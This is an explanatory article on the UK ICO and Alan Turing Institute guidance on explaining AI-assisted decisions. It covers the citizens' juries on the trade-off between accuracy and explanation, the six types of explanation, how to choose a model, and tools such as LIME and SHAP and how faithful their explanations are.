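# "Explaining decisions made with AI": the guidance of the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute

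## How the guidance came about and what the citizens' juries found

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) is guidance for UK organisations that use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote it with The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the national institute for data science and AI. It explains what organisations should tell the people affected, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening tool or a customer whom a bank's model marked as likely to default. Part 1 sets out concepts and law for data protection officers and compliance teams. Part 2 is a practical manual for technical teams, and Part 3 covers the roles, policies and records that senior managers need to put in place. The two bodies offer the guidance as good practice, not as a statutory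 code of practice under the Data Protection Act 2018. The binding duties to explain come from data protection law itself.

Data protection law applies when an organisation uses personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. An AI-assisted decision is any decision about a person that is based on the output of an AI model, such as a prediction that a borrower will default. The guidance covers both solely automated decisions, where the output takes effect without meaningful human involvement, and decisions with a "human in the loop", where a member of staff weighs the output with other information and then decides.

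### From industrial policy to guidance

The guidance originated in industrial policy. In October 2017 the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti published an independent review on how to grow the UK's AI industry. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) includes a proposal that the ICO and the Turing develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The proposal is listed under support for uptake of AI, next to a call for more export help for AI businesses. In April 2018 the government committed to the proposal in its AI Sector Deal, a package of measures agreed with industry, and listed it under data infrastructure.

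The two bodies called the work Project ExplAIn and published their research findings on 3 June 2019 in the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*. In *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, published the same day, ICO policy officer Hubbard (2019) promised a public consultation over the summer and the finished guidance in the autumn. Both were late. The draft appeared on 2 December 2019, when *ICO and The Alan Turing Institute open consultation*, by ICO executive director McDougall (2019), invited comments until 24 January 2020. The final version followed on 20 May 2020.

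### The two juries

Before drafting the guidance, the ICO wanted to know what the public expected. It chose citizens' juries over surveys and focus groups because it thought AI decisions were too complex for people to judge without time to learn about them. In a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the population hears expert witnesses over several days, deliberates, and answers set questions. The ICO commissioned the juries jointly with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester, which was studying public views of AI in healthcare. Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a British social enterprise, ran the project with the Jefferson Center, the American organisation whose founder devised the method. The first jury sat in Coventry from 18 to 22 February 2019 and the second in Manchester from 25 February to 1 March, with 18 jurors in each.

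The fullest account is *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). Two of its authors worked at the ICO. In all, 451 people applied, most through adverts on a job website. The organisers drew a sample to match the population of England by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched the sample's comfort with automated decisions to that of 2,074 adults in an earlier national survey. Telephone interviews screened out anyone with expertise or a conflict of interest, and each juror received £500 plus £25 in expenses. The match was fairly good but not exact, as a third of the jurors had degrees, against 27% of the population. The Jefferson Center describes the recruitment as random selection, which overstates how random it was, since every juror had volunteered and 32 of the 36 came through the job website.

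On the first two days, jurors heard one witness on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation and another on data protection law. Two more then argued opposite cases, Andre Freitas for putting accuracy first and Alan Winfield for putting explanation first. On days three and four, jurors considered four scenarios: diagnosing strokes in the National Health Service (NHS), matching donated kidneys to NHS patients, shortlisting job candidates at a private company, and choosing which offenders a police force should send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them.

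In every scenario, the organisation could choose one of three invented systems. System A was an expert system, built from hand-written rules, whose reasoning a person could trace from start to finish. System B was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Its users would know which factors mattered but not how. System C used deep learning and offered no explanation, because it was a black box model, one whose inner workings are opaque to people. Jurors discussed each scenario and then voted anonymously.

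| | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A: 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C: 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important for the individual | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

The last row comes from a separate question, and it qualifies the main result. Thirteen jurors thought an explanation was at least fairly important for a kidney patient, but only three would give up any accuracy to get one.

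Jurors who favoured accuracy in the medical cases cited saving lives and speed, and some thought an explanation could wait until after treatment. In the kidney case they worried about organs being rejected or wasted, and one Coventry group compared a match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls were drawn. They thought a less accurate shortlist did less harm in recruitment, because a vacancy may not have a single best candidate, and that feedback could help a rejected applicant do better next time.

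The jurors argued most passionately about criminal justice. Several doubted that software could judge a person's likelihood of reoffending, and they wanted the officer and the offender to be able to discuss the decision. Jurors worried about biased data mostly outside medicine, though some thought AI might reduce the effect of human recruiters' and police officers' prejudices.

Voting was similar in the two cities except on recruitment. Manchester's jurors divided evenly, six to each system, whereas 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B, which gave a partial explanation. The overall majority for partial explanation in recruitment was therefore due to Coventry's vote. The jurors in each city had deliberated together for four days, so their votes were not independent, and a persuasive speaker or a good small-group session could account for the difference.

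On the final day the jurors answered more general questions. None thought that organisations should explain AI decisions in every context, and only one wanted an explanation where a human decision-maker would not usually give one. Where a human would usually explain the decision, most jurors thought the AI explanation should be similar. The ICO and the Turing concluded that what people want to know depends on context, and this led to the five contextual factors in the guidance.

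### Whether the choice was a real one

van der Veer and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion, that a blanket legal entitlement to explanation might not serve citizens' preferences or their best interests, and that policy makers should consider setting rules domain by domain. The votes support this only so far as the choice put to the jurors resembles the one that organisations face.

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The organisers paired each level of explanation with a single level of accuracy, and used the same three accuracy figures for strokes and for job applications. They chose the figures to give jurors clear and consistent options, and did not claim that real systems perform that way. Moving from system A to system C cut wrong decisions from one in four to one in twenty. A juror who accepted having no explanation in return for that improvement might well have given up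 two percentage points of accuracy to get one, but the votes would not show this.

The ICO conceded much of this in the interim report. Some experts, and some of the industry participants it consulted later, called the dichotomy false because there are ways to explain even highly accurate systems. The ICO also accepted that the materials had arguably overstated accuracy and left out robustness, and that the questions may have led jurors to identify with the majority who receive a correct decision. The lottery comparison has this bias, since it describes the patient who got the kidney. The types of witnesses also differed between scenarios. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a stroke charity's support worker, but on hiring and policing they heard from professionals and not from any rejected applicant or offender.

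In reply, the organisers said that a forced choice was the only way to learn how much weight people put on explanations, and that it kept the task simple for jurors. They also wanted opinions on accurate but opaque systems, which they thought were rare in 2019 but likely to become more common. An independent panel of three had checked the materials for bias, and the researchers who analysed the jurors' reasoning had no part in running the juries. Each jury of 18 was small enough for everyone to take part in the discussion, and an identical second jury provided a comparison. These are fair defences of a study of how people reason, but they are weaker defences of the percentages, and 36 volunteers cannot represent national opinion.

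Later research has not settled whether explanation reduces accuracy, but it has narrowed the question. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model to identify which of 442,067 respondents to an American health survey had had a heart attack. They scored each model on how reliably it ranked people who had had one above people who had not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they removed two survey items that revealed the answer, a model whose workings a person can read directly scored 0.843 and the best of the other models scored 0.844. This measure differs from the jurors' percentage of correct decisions, but the gap is so much smaller than the jurors' twenty points that the difference in measures matters little.

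Other results are more mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque models outperformed interpretable ones by a limited margin, and a study of real policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *XNNTab* (2025), a new neural network beat the standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, but it was also designed to be interpretable, so the result is not evidence for the trade-off. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defends the older view that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict, especially on complex tasks, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) still lists the matter as contentious.

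How much accuracy a readable model loses seems to depend on the data. The loss is often small where the inputs are rows in a table, as an offender's record or a loan application largely is, but it may be substantial with images and other high-dimensional data. If so, the jurors who gave up ten or twenty points of accuracy for an explanation in the criminal justice scenario probably sacrificed far more than a real police force would need to. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that there is no trade-off where a simple model does as well as a complex one, and they suggest that healthcare developers could run the two side by side and show users both results.

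A recent experiment on hiring avoids the juries' main flaw by varying accuracy and explanation separately. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose repeatedly between pairs of hypothetical screening systems. A meaningful explanation raised the chance that a respondent would choose a system by 12.8 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants raised it by 28.5 points, human involvement in the decision by 27.2, and the right to human review of a rejection by 15.6. So applicants do want explanations, but they want accuracy and human involvement much more, at least in the United States and in hypothetical choices. The effect of an explanation also held steady as the error rate rose, which suggests that people want explanations for more than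 catching mistakes.

The jurors in Coventry and Manchester could not vote for a human decision-maker. The RSA, a British charity that held its own citizens' juries on AI, found that participants wanted human oversight of AI decisions in criminal justice, feared a lack of explainability in recruitment, and worried chiefly about empathy in healthcare. In a survey for *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of AI that reasons in ways people recognise, most participants rated accuracy essential, and over half rated truthful explanations of how the system makes its decisions essential or very desirable.

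### Industry's answer

In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing took the jury findings to three roundtables in London. One was for data scientists and researchers, one for chief data officers and other executives, and one for data protection officers, lawyers and consultants. Of the participants, 43 came from the private sector, nine from the public sector and five from charities and similar bodies. Few small firms took part.

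Participants generally found the jurors' demands modest and achievable. According to the ICO, the executives went further and thought that some organisations used technical infeasibility as an excuse, when the real obstacle was more likely a lack of money and staff. Executives control budgets but do not build models, so their view deserves some caution. If they were right, though, the dilemma put to the jurors was largely about spending.

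Participants in the roundtables worried that too much detail might feed distrust, expose trade secrets, disclose other people's personal data, or help applicants game the system. Many organisations had not decided who was responsible for explaining AI decisions, and buying a system off the shelf made this harder. Participants also disagreed about the jurors' wish for human-like explanations. Some thought it unreasonable to ask more of AI than of people. Others answered that people often give self-serving explanations and that AI should meet a higher standard. Participants asked the ICO to distinguish legal requirements from good practice in the guidance.

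The draft of December 2019 evidently did not do this well enough. In its summary of the consultation, the ICO (2020) counted 42 survey responses and 26 emails, with 33 responses from the private sector. Most were favourable. Thirty of 39 respondents found the explanation types clear, 34 of 39 found the principles helpful, and 26 of 29 thought it feasible to produce the policies the draft described. But several took the document for a guide to legal compliance, partly because it told organisations they "will need to" do certain things. Many believed they had to give every person all the information listed. Others found Part 2 too long and technical, or complained that the draft assumed organisations had built their own systems, when many buy them. Sixteen of 33 thought steps were missing, and half did not feel confident about training staff to interpret a system's output.

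In response, the ICO softened the wording, moved technical material to an annexe, added advice on buying systems, expanded the section on training, and renamed the "steps" as "tasks" to avoid implying that their order was compulsory. It responded less persuasively to the complaint that the draft contained nothing written for the people organisations make decisions about. It replied that the juries had ensured that the guidance represented the public's views, and that the explanation types drew on what jurors had said. But according to the ICO's interim report, the organisers never asked jurors to consider the content, format or timing of an explanation.

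Some respondents asked the ICO to discuss the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which each jury had spent five days considering. The ICO declined, saying the topic belonged in its separate framework for auditing AI.

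## What the guidance counts as an explanation

In the chapter *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO and the Turing start from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear. They argue that no standard set of information will do this, because what makes a decision clear depends on who is asking. The decision recipient (the person the decision is about) may need different information from the implementer (the member of staff who uses the AI output to make the decision), and an auditor who checks the system later may need something different again.

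The guidance describes six types of explanation, which organisations can combine to suit the case. It divides each type into a process-based explanation of how the organisation designed, tested and governed the system, and an outcome-based explanation of what happened in a particular decision. A bank that refuses a loan gives a process-based explanation when it describes how it checked its model for bias, and an outcome-based one when it tells the customer that her existing debts counted most against her.

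| Type | Question it answers | Process-based content | Outcome-based content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did the organisation reach this decision? | How the organisation chose its model and set up its data and procedures so that it could give meaningful reasons | Which inputs mattered most, what they mean in everyday language, and how the statistical result applies to this person; also how the system meets its formal specification |
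| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and who can review the decision? | Who does what at each stage, including outside suppliers, and who is ultimately accountable | Strictly speaking none, but people should learn how to ask for a human review, whom to contact and what happens next |
| Data | What data went into the decision? | Where the training and test data came from, who chose them, and how the organisation checked their quality and representativeness | Which data the system used in this case and where they came from; sometimes, what the resulting category means |
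| Fairness | Is the system unbiased, and did it treat this person equitably? | What the organisation did to reduce bias, why it chose those measures, and what its tests found | How the chosen definition of fairness applied to this decision, and how similar people fared |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable, secure and robust is the system? | How the organisation measures, tests and monitors each of these qualities | Assurance that the system ran properly for this decision, with test results and their uncertainty |
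| Impact | What could the decision mean for this person and for society? | How the organisation assessed likely effects, reduced harmful ones and plans to monitor them | What each possible outcome means for this person and, in some cases, what different behaviour would have changed |

The division into process and outcome doesn't fit every type of explanation equally well. The ICO concedes that the responsibility explanation is "in a strict sense, entirely process-based", because it concerns who governs the system. The items listed under outcome are advice on what the person can do next. The ICO also wants a review of a decision to involve someone who implemented it. That person can explain the decision but makes the review less independent, and a solely automated decision has no such person.

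A safety and performance explanation is also hard to tie to a single case. The two bodies accept that an organisation may not be able to guarantee accuracy for an individual. The accuracy figures they list as outcome-based come from tests on other people's data, so a patient can learn from them how often the system is right, but not whether it was right about her.

Explanation in the guidance is broader than interpretability, which is how well a person can follow the way a model turns inputs into outputs. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) divides technical explanations into local ones, which give the reason for one decision, such as a low income behind a refused loan, and global ones, which show how a model decides in general. Both would come under rationale in the guidance. Most process-based content concerns the organisation's conduct, so it fits neither category. Even when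 a model is perfectly interpretable, a customer still needs someone to tell her, in words she understands, how it applied to her.

### Principles and context

The ICO's *The principles to follow* connects the types of explanation to four principles. Being transparent calls for rationale and data explanations, and being accountable calls for responsibility explanations. Reflecting on impacts calls for explanations of fairness, of safety and performance, and of impact. Considering context has no type of its own because it governs the choice among them.

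The guidance extends the principles of transparency and accountability in the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that the UK kept from the EU after Brexit. Transparency includes telling people in advance that an organisation will use AI to help make decisions about them, and why, but this doesn't explain any particular decision. The ICO doesn't always distinguish transparency from explanation. Its *Guidance on AI and data protection* refers readers to *Explaining decisions made with AI* for its main advice on both "transparency and explainability".

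Reflecting on impacts goes furthest beyond data protection. The ICO reasons that AI systems increasingly take over human judgements, yet nobody can hold the systems themselves to account. Organisations should therefore consider a system's effects from the start, including those on social cohesion, the biosphere and future generations.

In the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute describe five factors that help organisations decide which types of explanation to put first. The advice draws on findings like those from the ICO's research. According to ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions*, that research found that people's expectations depended on how important and urgent a decision was, whether they could change what it was based on, and how much scope there was for bias.

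"Explaining decisions made with AI" calls the domain, meaning the sector or setting, perhaps the most crucial factor in choosing which explanations to give. In a safety-critical setting, people will want explanations of safety and performance. Where discrimination is a common worry, they will want explanations of fairness. A site that recommends products can usually give a basic rationale and say who is responsible. But if it shows advertisements for leadership jobs mainly to men, explanations of fairness and impact become important too.

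The impact factor is how severely a decision can affect someone. Fairness, safety and performance, and impact explanations are more important when the consequences are serious. But rationale and responsibility explanations can matter just as much if the person could change the data or dispute what the model inferred from it. Five of the six types can therefore be relevant to a grave decision, so this factor doesn't narrow the choice much.

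When a decision is urgent, explanations of impact and of safety and performance take priority, since people with little time want to know what happens next and whether they can rely on the system. The audience also matters, because people who know the field can make more use of a rationale, and people with technical knowledge more use of performance figures. Others may gain more from knowing whom to ask, and may prefer to leave the reasons to an expert such as their doctor. As a general rule, the ICO advises organisations to meet the needs of the most vulnerable people they make decisions about.

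The data factor depends on whether the data are social, such as spending records, or biophysical, such as genes or scans. Data and fairness explanations matter more for social data, because people are more likely to question whether the organisation should have used them. A rationale also matters more, because it can show a refused borrower what to change. A rationale can still help with biophysical data, but patients may prefer to hear what the result means for them and whether the system is safe.

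The two bodies add that people are less likely to disagree with an output based on data they can't change. This is the weakest part of their reasoning, since a patient can still doubt a diagnosis based on her genes, and a job applicant has good reason to object if her ethnicity counted against her.

### A CV filter and a cancer detector

Two examples in the ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* show how to choose which explanations to prioritise. In both, the organisation starts with rationale and responsibility because it expects that most people will need to know why it reached the decision and who is accountable for it.

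In one example, a company uses AI to sort job applicants into those to reject and those to invite to interview. The model searches CVs for social and demographic patterns, and its training data may reflect past discrimination. If people who attended all-male schools have often gone on to well-paid executive jobs, the model may favour applicants from such schools and so disadvantage everyone who isn't a man. The company therefore needs a fairness explanation. Applicants may also want impact and data explanations.

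In the other example, a hospital uses image recognition to help a radiologist find cancer in MRI scans. The model has learned from millions of images but may fail unexpectedly on a pattern that wasn't in them, and such a failure could cause the patient catastrophic harm. The additional priority here is the safety and performance explanation. A fairness explanation might also matter, for instance to show that the tool works for different demographic groups.

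The ICO attributes the difference to the domain and the kind of harm at stake. Another reason is that a hospital can often check a prediction against something independent of its own past judgements, such as a biopsy, so a high accuracy rate is useful to the patient. A recruiter may have only records of who got hired and promoted in a biased labour market. A model tested against those records can score well by reproducing the bias, so an applicant learns little from its accuracy and needs to know whether the pattern it reproduces is fair.

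Even a fairness explanation may not reveal the problem. The ICO suggests that organisations could use a counterfactual, a what-if comparison, to show whether a similar person of a different gender would receive the same decision. If the filter uses the applicant's school but not gender, changing the gender changes nothing, and the applicant gets a reassuring answer even though the model still favours men. The ICO also suggests showing either that different groups receive similar outcomes or that protected characteristics, such as sex and race, played no part. The filter could meet the second condition by ignoring sex and still produce very unequal outcomes. The ICO does tell developers to look for hidden proxies such as the school, but an applicant has to trust that they did.

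In the ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, a hospital first tells the patient the rationale, the impact, who is responsible, and how safe and accurate the system is. It provides the data and fairness explanations as additional information, on paper or in an app. The hospital expects fairness questions to be mainly about who is represented in the training images. If some groups are missing from those images, the tool may be less accurate for them. A patient from one of those groups would need the fairness information to judge whether the accuracy figure she heard first applies to her.

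The guidance also contains a mistake that matters most in a case like this. The 2020 text gives "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives" as an example of how an organisation might measure accuracy. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, so it concerns false positives, such as healthy patients whom the tool flags as having cancer. Sensitivity concerns false negatives, or missed cancers, because it is the share of people with the disease whom the tool correctly flags.

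Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer and a tool flags 50 people, all correctly. Its precision is 100%, but its sensitivity is 50%, because it has missed half the cancers. Developers who followed the ICO's example literally might make a tool more cautious about flagging tumours and so miss more of them. Leslie and Briggs (2021) repeated the error in the Turing's workbook on the guidance, and it was still in the ICO's web version in July 2026.

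### Accuracy, reasons and the juries

The advice is to start with rationale and responsibility, but the juries voted strongly for accuracy over explanation in both medical scenarios. If patients care so much more about accuracy, it isn't obvious why a hospital should start with the reasons for a decision.

The ICO answers in part that giving these types priority means documenting them first, though not necessarily telling patients about them first. An organisation may leave them out of the first layer of information, although the ICO recommends including them somewhere in the explanation where practical. According to the guidance, people who don't need the reasons may still want reassurance about safety, which the safety and performance type is meant to provide. In the cancer case, the rationale also helps the medical staff judge whether to believe the system.

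This is a good answer about what patients should be told, but a less complete one about what hospitals should build. The same advice tells organisations to prioritise the intelligibility of their model from the outset, which could steer them towards the simpler systems that the jurors rejected for medicine. The hospital in the ICO's example avoids this conflict by choosing an opaque neural network and adding tools that highlight the suspicious areas of a scan. Patients keep the network's accuracy and also get something like a reason, though its quality depends on how faithfully the tools represent what the network did.

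Wanting an accurate system is also different from wanting to be told how accurate it is. A hospital can provide an accurate diagnosis without describing its tests, and describing them doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate. The organisers never asked jurors what an explanation should contain, so the votes can't show that patients want this information, though it is reasonable to guess that people who care about accuracy do.

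### Reasons and justification

According to the ICO, the primary aim of an explanation is "justifying a particular result" to the person it affects. To do this, an organisation must show that the people who developed the system acted responsibly and make the reasoning behind the outcome clear. These are separate tasks, since a bank might truthfully explain that it refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode without justifying the refusal.

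The main objection to such a broad concept is that much of it is assurance about governance. A rejected applicant could receive a truthful account of the company's management, bias tests, security and thinking about social impact, most of which she couldn't check, and still not know why it rejected her. The guidance gives some grounds for this objection. In its discussion of distrust, the ICO advises that fairness and safety explanations can reassure people without going deeply into a complex rationale. It also lists trust or reassurance as a purpose of four of the six types of explanation.

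Legal scholars and philosophers have debated the same distinction, mostly in relation to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the source of the UK GDPR. Moerel and Storm (2018), in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, asked whether the regulation entitles people to information, explanation or justification. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, argued that it requires causal explanations of what produced a decision, descriptive explanations of the system and its possible effects, and justificatory explanations of why the decision is good. They think a person contesting a decision needs both the causal and the justificatory explanation. On that view, a fairness explanation can't replace a rationale.

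Gillis and Simons (2019) put justification before explanation in *Explanation < Justification*. They imagine a driver left paralysed after a wheel comes off a car that Ford had serviced the month before. An account of the forces and molecules involved would be true but irrelevant, because the driver wants Ford to justify how this could happen after a service. They argue that people likewise need institutions to justify the rules in their models, and that describing those rules helps only if it contributes to the justification. They also worry that a technical explanation can distract people from the lack of a justification. If Facebook showed users how their feeds would change if they were of another sex or lived elsewhere, many might feel satisfied even though the company had not said why it ranks posts as it does.

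Gillis and Simons's argument supports the guidance's process-based content but not its choice of audience. They think institutions owe this justification mainly to regulators with the information and power to act on it. People struggle to understand even simple disclosures, and may not act on the ones they do understand. In their account, an institution is accountable only to someone who can impose a sanction for an inadequate justification. A job applicant who reads about a company's bias tests can complain or ask for a review, but has little power of her own over the company.

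Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and argue that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model that nobody can explain. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right. They argue that tools that approximate a black box model after the event are supposed to provide motivating reasons but provide normative ones at most. They would judge a system that allocates donated organs by whether the resulting distribution is ethically acceptable. They compare trusting such a model to trusting paracetamol, which works although scientists don't fully understand how. The jurors who accepted an unexplained system for kidney matching may have reasoned similarly.

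To show that understanding a system isn't enough to make people trust it, Babic and colleagues imagine an open and otherwise fair organ queue that penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Learning of the rule would make people trust the system less. But this is also a good argument for explanation, because patients could object to the rule only if they knew about it. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose a form of transparency that both explains and justifies the system. They object to reducing explanation to making a black box's individual decisions interpretable afterwards, because this could mislead the public about the values in a model's design. *“Just” Algorithms* (2021) also treats justification as an addition to explanation.

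These arguments make a good case for asking organisations to justify their systems, but not for accepting a justification in place of reasons. Some of the broader content helps people directly. An applicant needs to know what data the company used to spot an error, and whom to contact to have it corrected. Information about fairness can matter as much as the rationale. If a woman learns that a filter marked her down for a gap in employment, she may reasonably ask whether it does the same to everyone who took parental leave.

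The case is weaker for general accounts of security or social impact. These would be the same for every applicant, whether the company rejected or invited them, so they can't explain why it rejected this one. They may still help someone decide whether to use a service, and the ICO recommends impact explanations partly for use before a decision. But the guidance counts all of this as explanation without setting a minimum amount of reasoning about the individual case. The two bodies clearly intend organisations to give both reasons and assurance, but an organisation that finds reasons hard to produce could give mostly assurance.

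## How an organisation is meant to produce an explanation

Part 2 of the guidance divides the work into six tasks. The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* acknowledges that the tasks may overlap or repeat, and that an organisation may prefer its own plan. An invented bank that wants a model to help it decide on loans can illustrate the tasks.

The bank starts by choosing which types of explanation to prioritise. The ICO's *Task 1* calls this "explanation-by-design", because the choice should come before the bank designs or buys anything. Here the bank would prioritise rationale, responsibility and fairness, and write down why.

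The bank then prepares its data. The ICO's *Task 2* advises using inputs that people already understand, such as income, and not blending them into abstract ones. The bank should check that its records represent the people who apply for loans, give more weight to under-represented groups, and look for inputs such as postcode that can stand in for race. The ICO also describes PROV, a standard format for recording where data came from and who handled them. The bank could use PROV to trace a decision back to its data, but it would need other methods to explain the model itself.

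For this task, the ICO suggests that people who label training data should record their reasons, for example by labelling an X-ray "this x-ray contains a tumour because…". When the system later flags a new X-ray, staff can look up the most similar training images and use those reasons in the explanation. That explanation could be wrong, because the reasons are the labeller's and the model may have responded to something else, such as a mark left by a particular scanner.

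### Choosing a model

The ICO's *Task 3* covers which model to use, and its advice has the largest consequences. The organisation should first consider its domain and the possible impact on people. In lending, according to the ICO, standards for justifying decisions largely require a transparent model. The organisation should also compare the performance and interpretability of any new system with those of the one it would replace.

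The choice of model also depends on the type of data. For social or demographic data, including measurements of human behaviour, the ICO advises organisations to prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black box models, because of the risk of discrimination. It gives the same advice for unconventional data, such as phone sensor readings or social media posts, when they support decisions about individuals. A lender that uses GPS location to assess credit risk must also record what the location is meant to reveal about the borrower.

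More complex models may suit biological or physical data used for scientific insight or for a function such as steering a vehicle. If the application is safety-critical, the organisation should give heavy weight to safety and performance when choosing a model. An organisation that uses both kinds of data to make decisions about people should consider bias as well as safety and performance.

An organisation may still choose a black box model, but only if it has thought through the risks in advance and decided that its use case and resources support responsible use. It also needs supplementary explanation tools good enough to reduce those risks and to give people meaningful information about the reasons for a result. It should record how it made this choice.

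The ICO sorts the common models as follows.

| | Models | How they produce an output |
|---|---|---|
| Largely interpretable | Linear regression, logistic regression, generalised linear models, generalised additive models, regularised regression (LASSO and ridge) | Add up the separate effects of the inputs |
| | Decision trees; rule or decision lists and sets | Follow a series of if-then rules |
| | Supersparse linear integer models | Add up a few whole-number points, as on a scorecard |
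| | K-nearest neighbour; case-based reasoning, including prototypes | Compare the case with similar known cases |
| | Naïve Bayes | Combines the evidence from each input as if the inputs were independent |
| Largely black box | Random forests and other ensemble methods | Combine the outputs of many models |
| | Support vector machines | Draw a boundary between groups after transforming the data |
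| | Artificial neural networks | Pass the inputs through layers of simple calculations |

The ICO admits that the division is rough. People can reason about only a few variables at a time, so a decision tree with thousands of branches may be no easier to follow than a black box. The ICO doesn't say how much extra accuracy would justify an opaque model for social data. The question may seldom arise for data in rows and columns, since the readable model lost little accuracy in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' comparison.

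Some banks and insurers use an interpretable model for decisions about customers and train a black box "challenger" on the same data, to benchmark the first model or find useful inputs for it. The ICO accepts this if the organisation documents it. If the challenger's results influence actual decisions, the challenger has to meet the same standard of explanation as the first model.

### Finding the reasons for a result

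Suppose the bank follows the rule and chooses logistic regression. Its invented formula is:

log-odds of repayment = −2 + 0.5 × income in £10,000s − 1.5 × missed payments

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of repaying to the probability of not repaying. If the log-odds are L, the probability of repaying is 1 / (1 + e^−L). The bank approves a loan if this probability is 0.35 or more, which is far too low for a real lender but keeps the numbers simple.

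| Applicant | Log-odds | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns £30,000, one missed payment | −2 + 1.5 − 1.5 = −2 | 0.12 | Refused |
| Earns £30,000, no missed payment | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 | Approved |
| Earns about £57,600, one missed payment | −2 + 2.88 − 1.5 = −0.62 | 0.35 | Only just approved |

The formula is a global explanation, since for every applicant a missed payment lowers the score as much as £30,000 of income raises it. The local explanation for the applicant in the top row is that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. The ICO also values this kind of model for its monotonicity, which means that an increase in an input always pushes the result the same way. For example, more income never lowers an applicant's score.

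If the bank had chosen a neural network, it would have no such formula to read and would need supplementary explanation tools. The ICO's *Annexe 3* describes the main ones and their limits.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation) fits a simple model around one decision. It would generate many imaginary applicants with slightly different incomes and payment records, obtain the network's prediction for each, and give most weight to those closest to the real applicant. It would then fit a linear regression to these predictions, and the coefficients would show which inputs mattered in cases like hers. There is no settled way to decide how close an imaginary applicant must be to count heavily, and a small change in that setting can produce a very different explanation.

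SHAP (Shapley Additive ExPlanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. To measure an input's contribution, it compares the model's prediction using the input's actual value with its prediction using a stand-in value, repeats this for every combination of the other inputs, and averages the differences. For the bank's simple formula, this amounts to comparing the applicant with an average one. If the average applicant earned £40,000 and had 0.2 missed payments, SHAP would attribute −0.5 of the gap in log-odds to income and −1.2 to the missed payment. If the average applicant earned £30,000 instead, SHAP would attribute none of the gap to income. SHAP is slow when there are many inputs, and its usual sampling method assumes that inputs are unrelated, though income and missed payments probably are related.

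A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different result, as the second and third rows of the table do. It is easy to understand and may help the applicant act, but many changes might have led to a different result, and the choice among them may be arbitrary. It also does not show how the model works internally, so the ICO recommends combining it with other tools.

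### How faithful the tools are

The ICO suggests fidelity as the primary goal when choosing these tools, meaning that the explanation should closely match how the model behaves. Without fidelity, the bank might tell the applicant that her income was the problem, and she could spend years earning more without ever checking whether the missed payment was recorded in error.

The ICO recommends the statistic R² for judging how well a simple model imitates a complex one, with 1 being a perfect match. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's simple models had a median R² of 0.545 near the case they were explaining, so a typical explanation missed almost half the variation it was supposed to capture. A fifth of the models scored below 0.5.

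Results also differ between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness check in 6% of cases on Californian house prices, but SHAP failed in 26% and LIME in 20% on wine quality. Both tools did much better than random explanations on a related measure. Still, a bank has to test the tool on its own model rather than rely on results from someone else's data.

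Choosing a test of fidelity is difficult too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the inputs named in the explanation and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a model penalises anyone with either a missed payment or a large overdraft, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the missed payment does well on the first measure, because the missed payment is enough to trigger the penalty. It does badly on the second, because the overdraft still triggers the penalty when the missed payment is removed. The ICO advises organisations to seek high fidelity but doesn't specify which measure to use.

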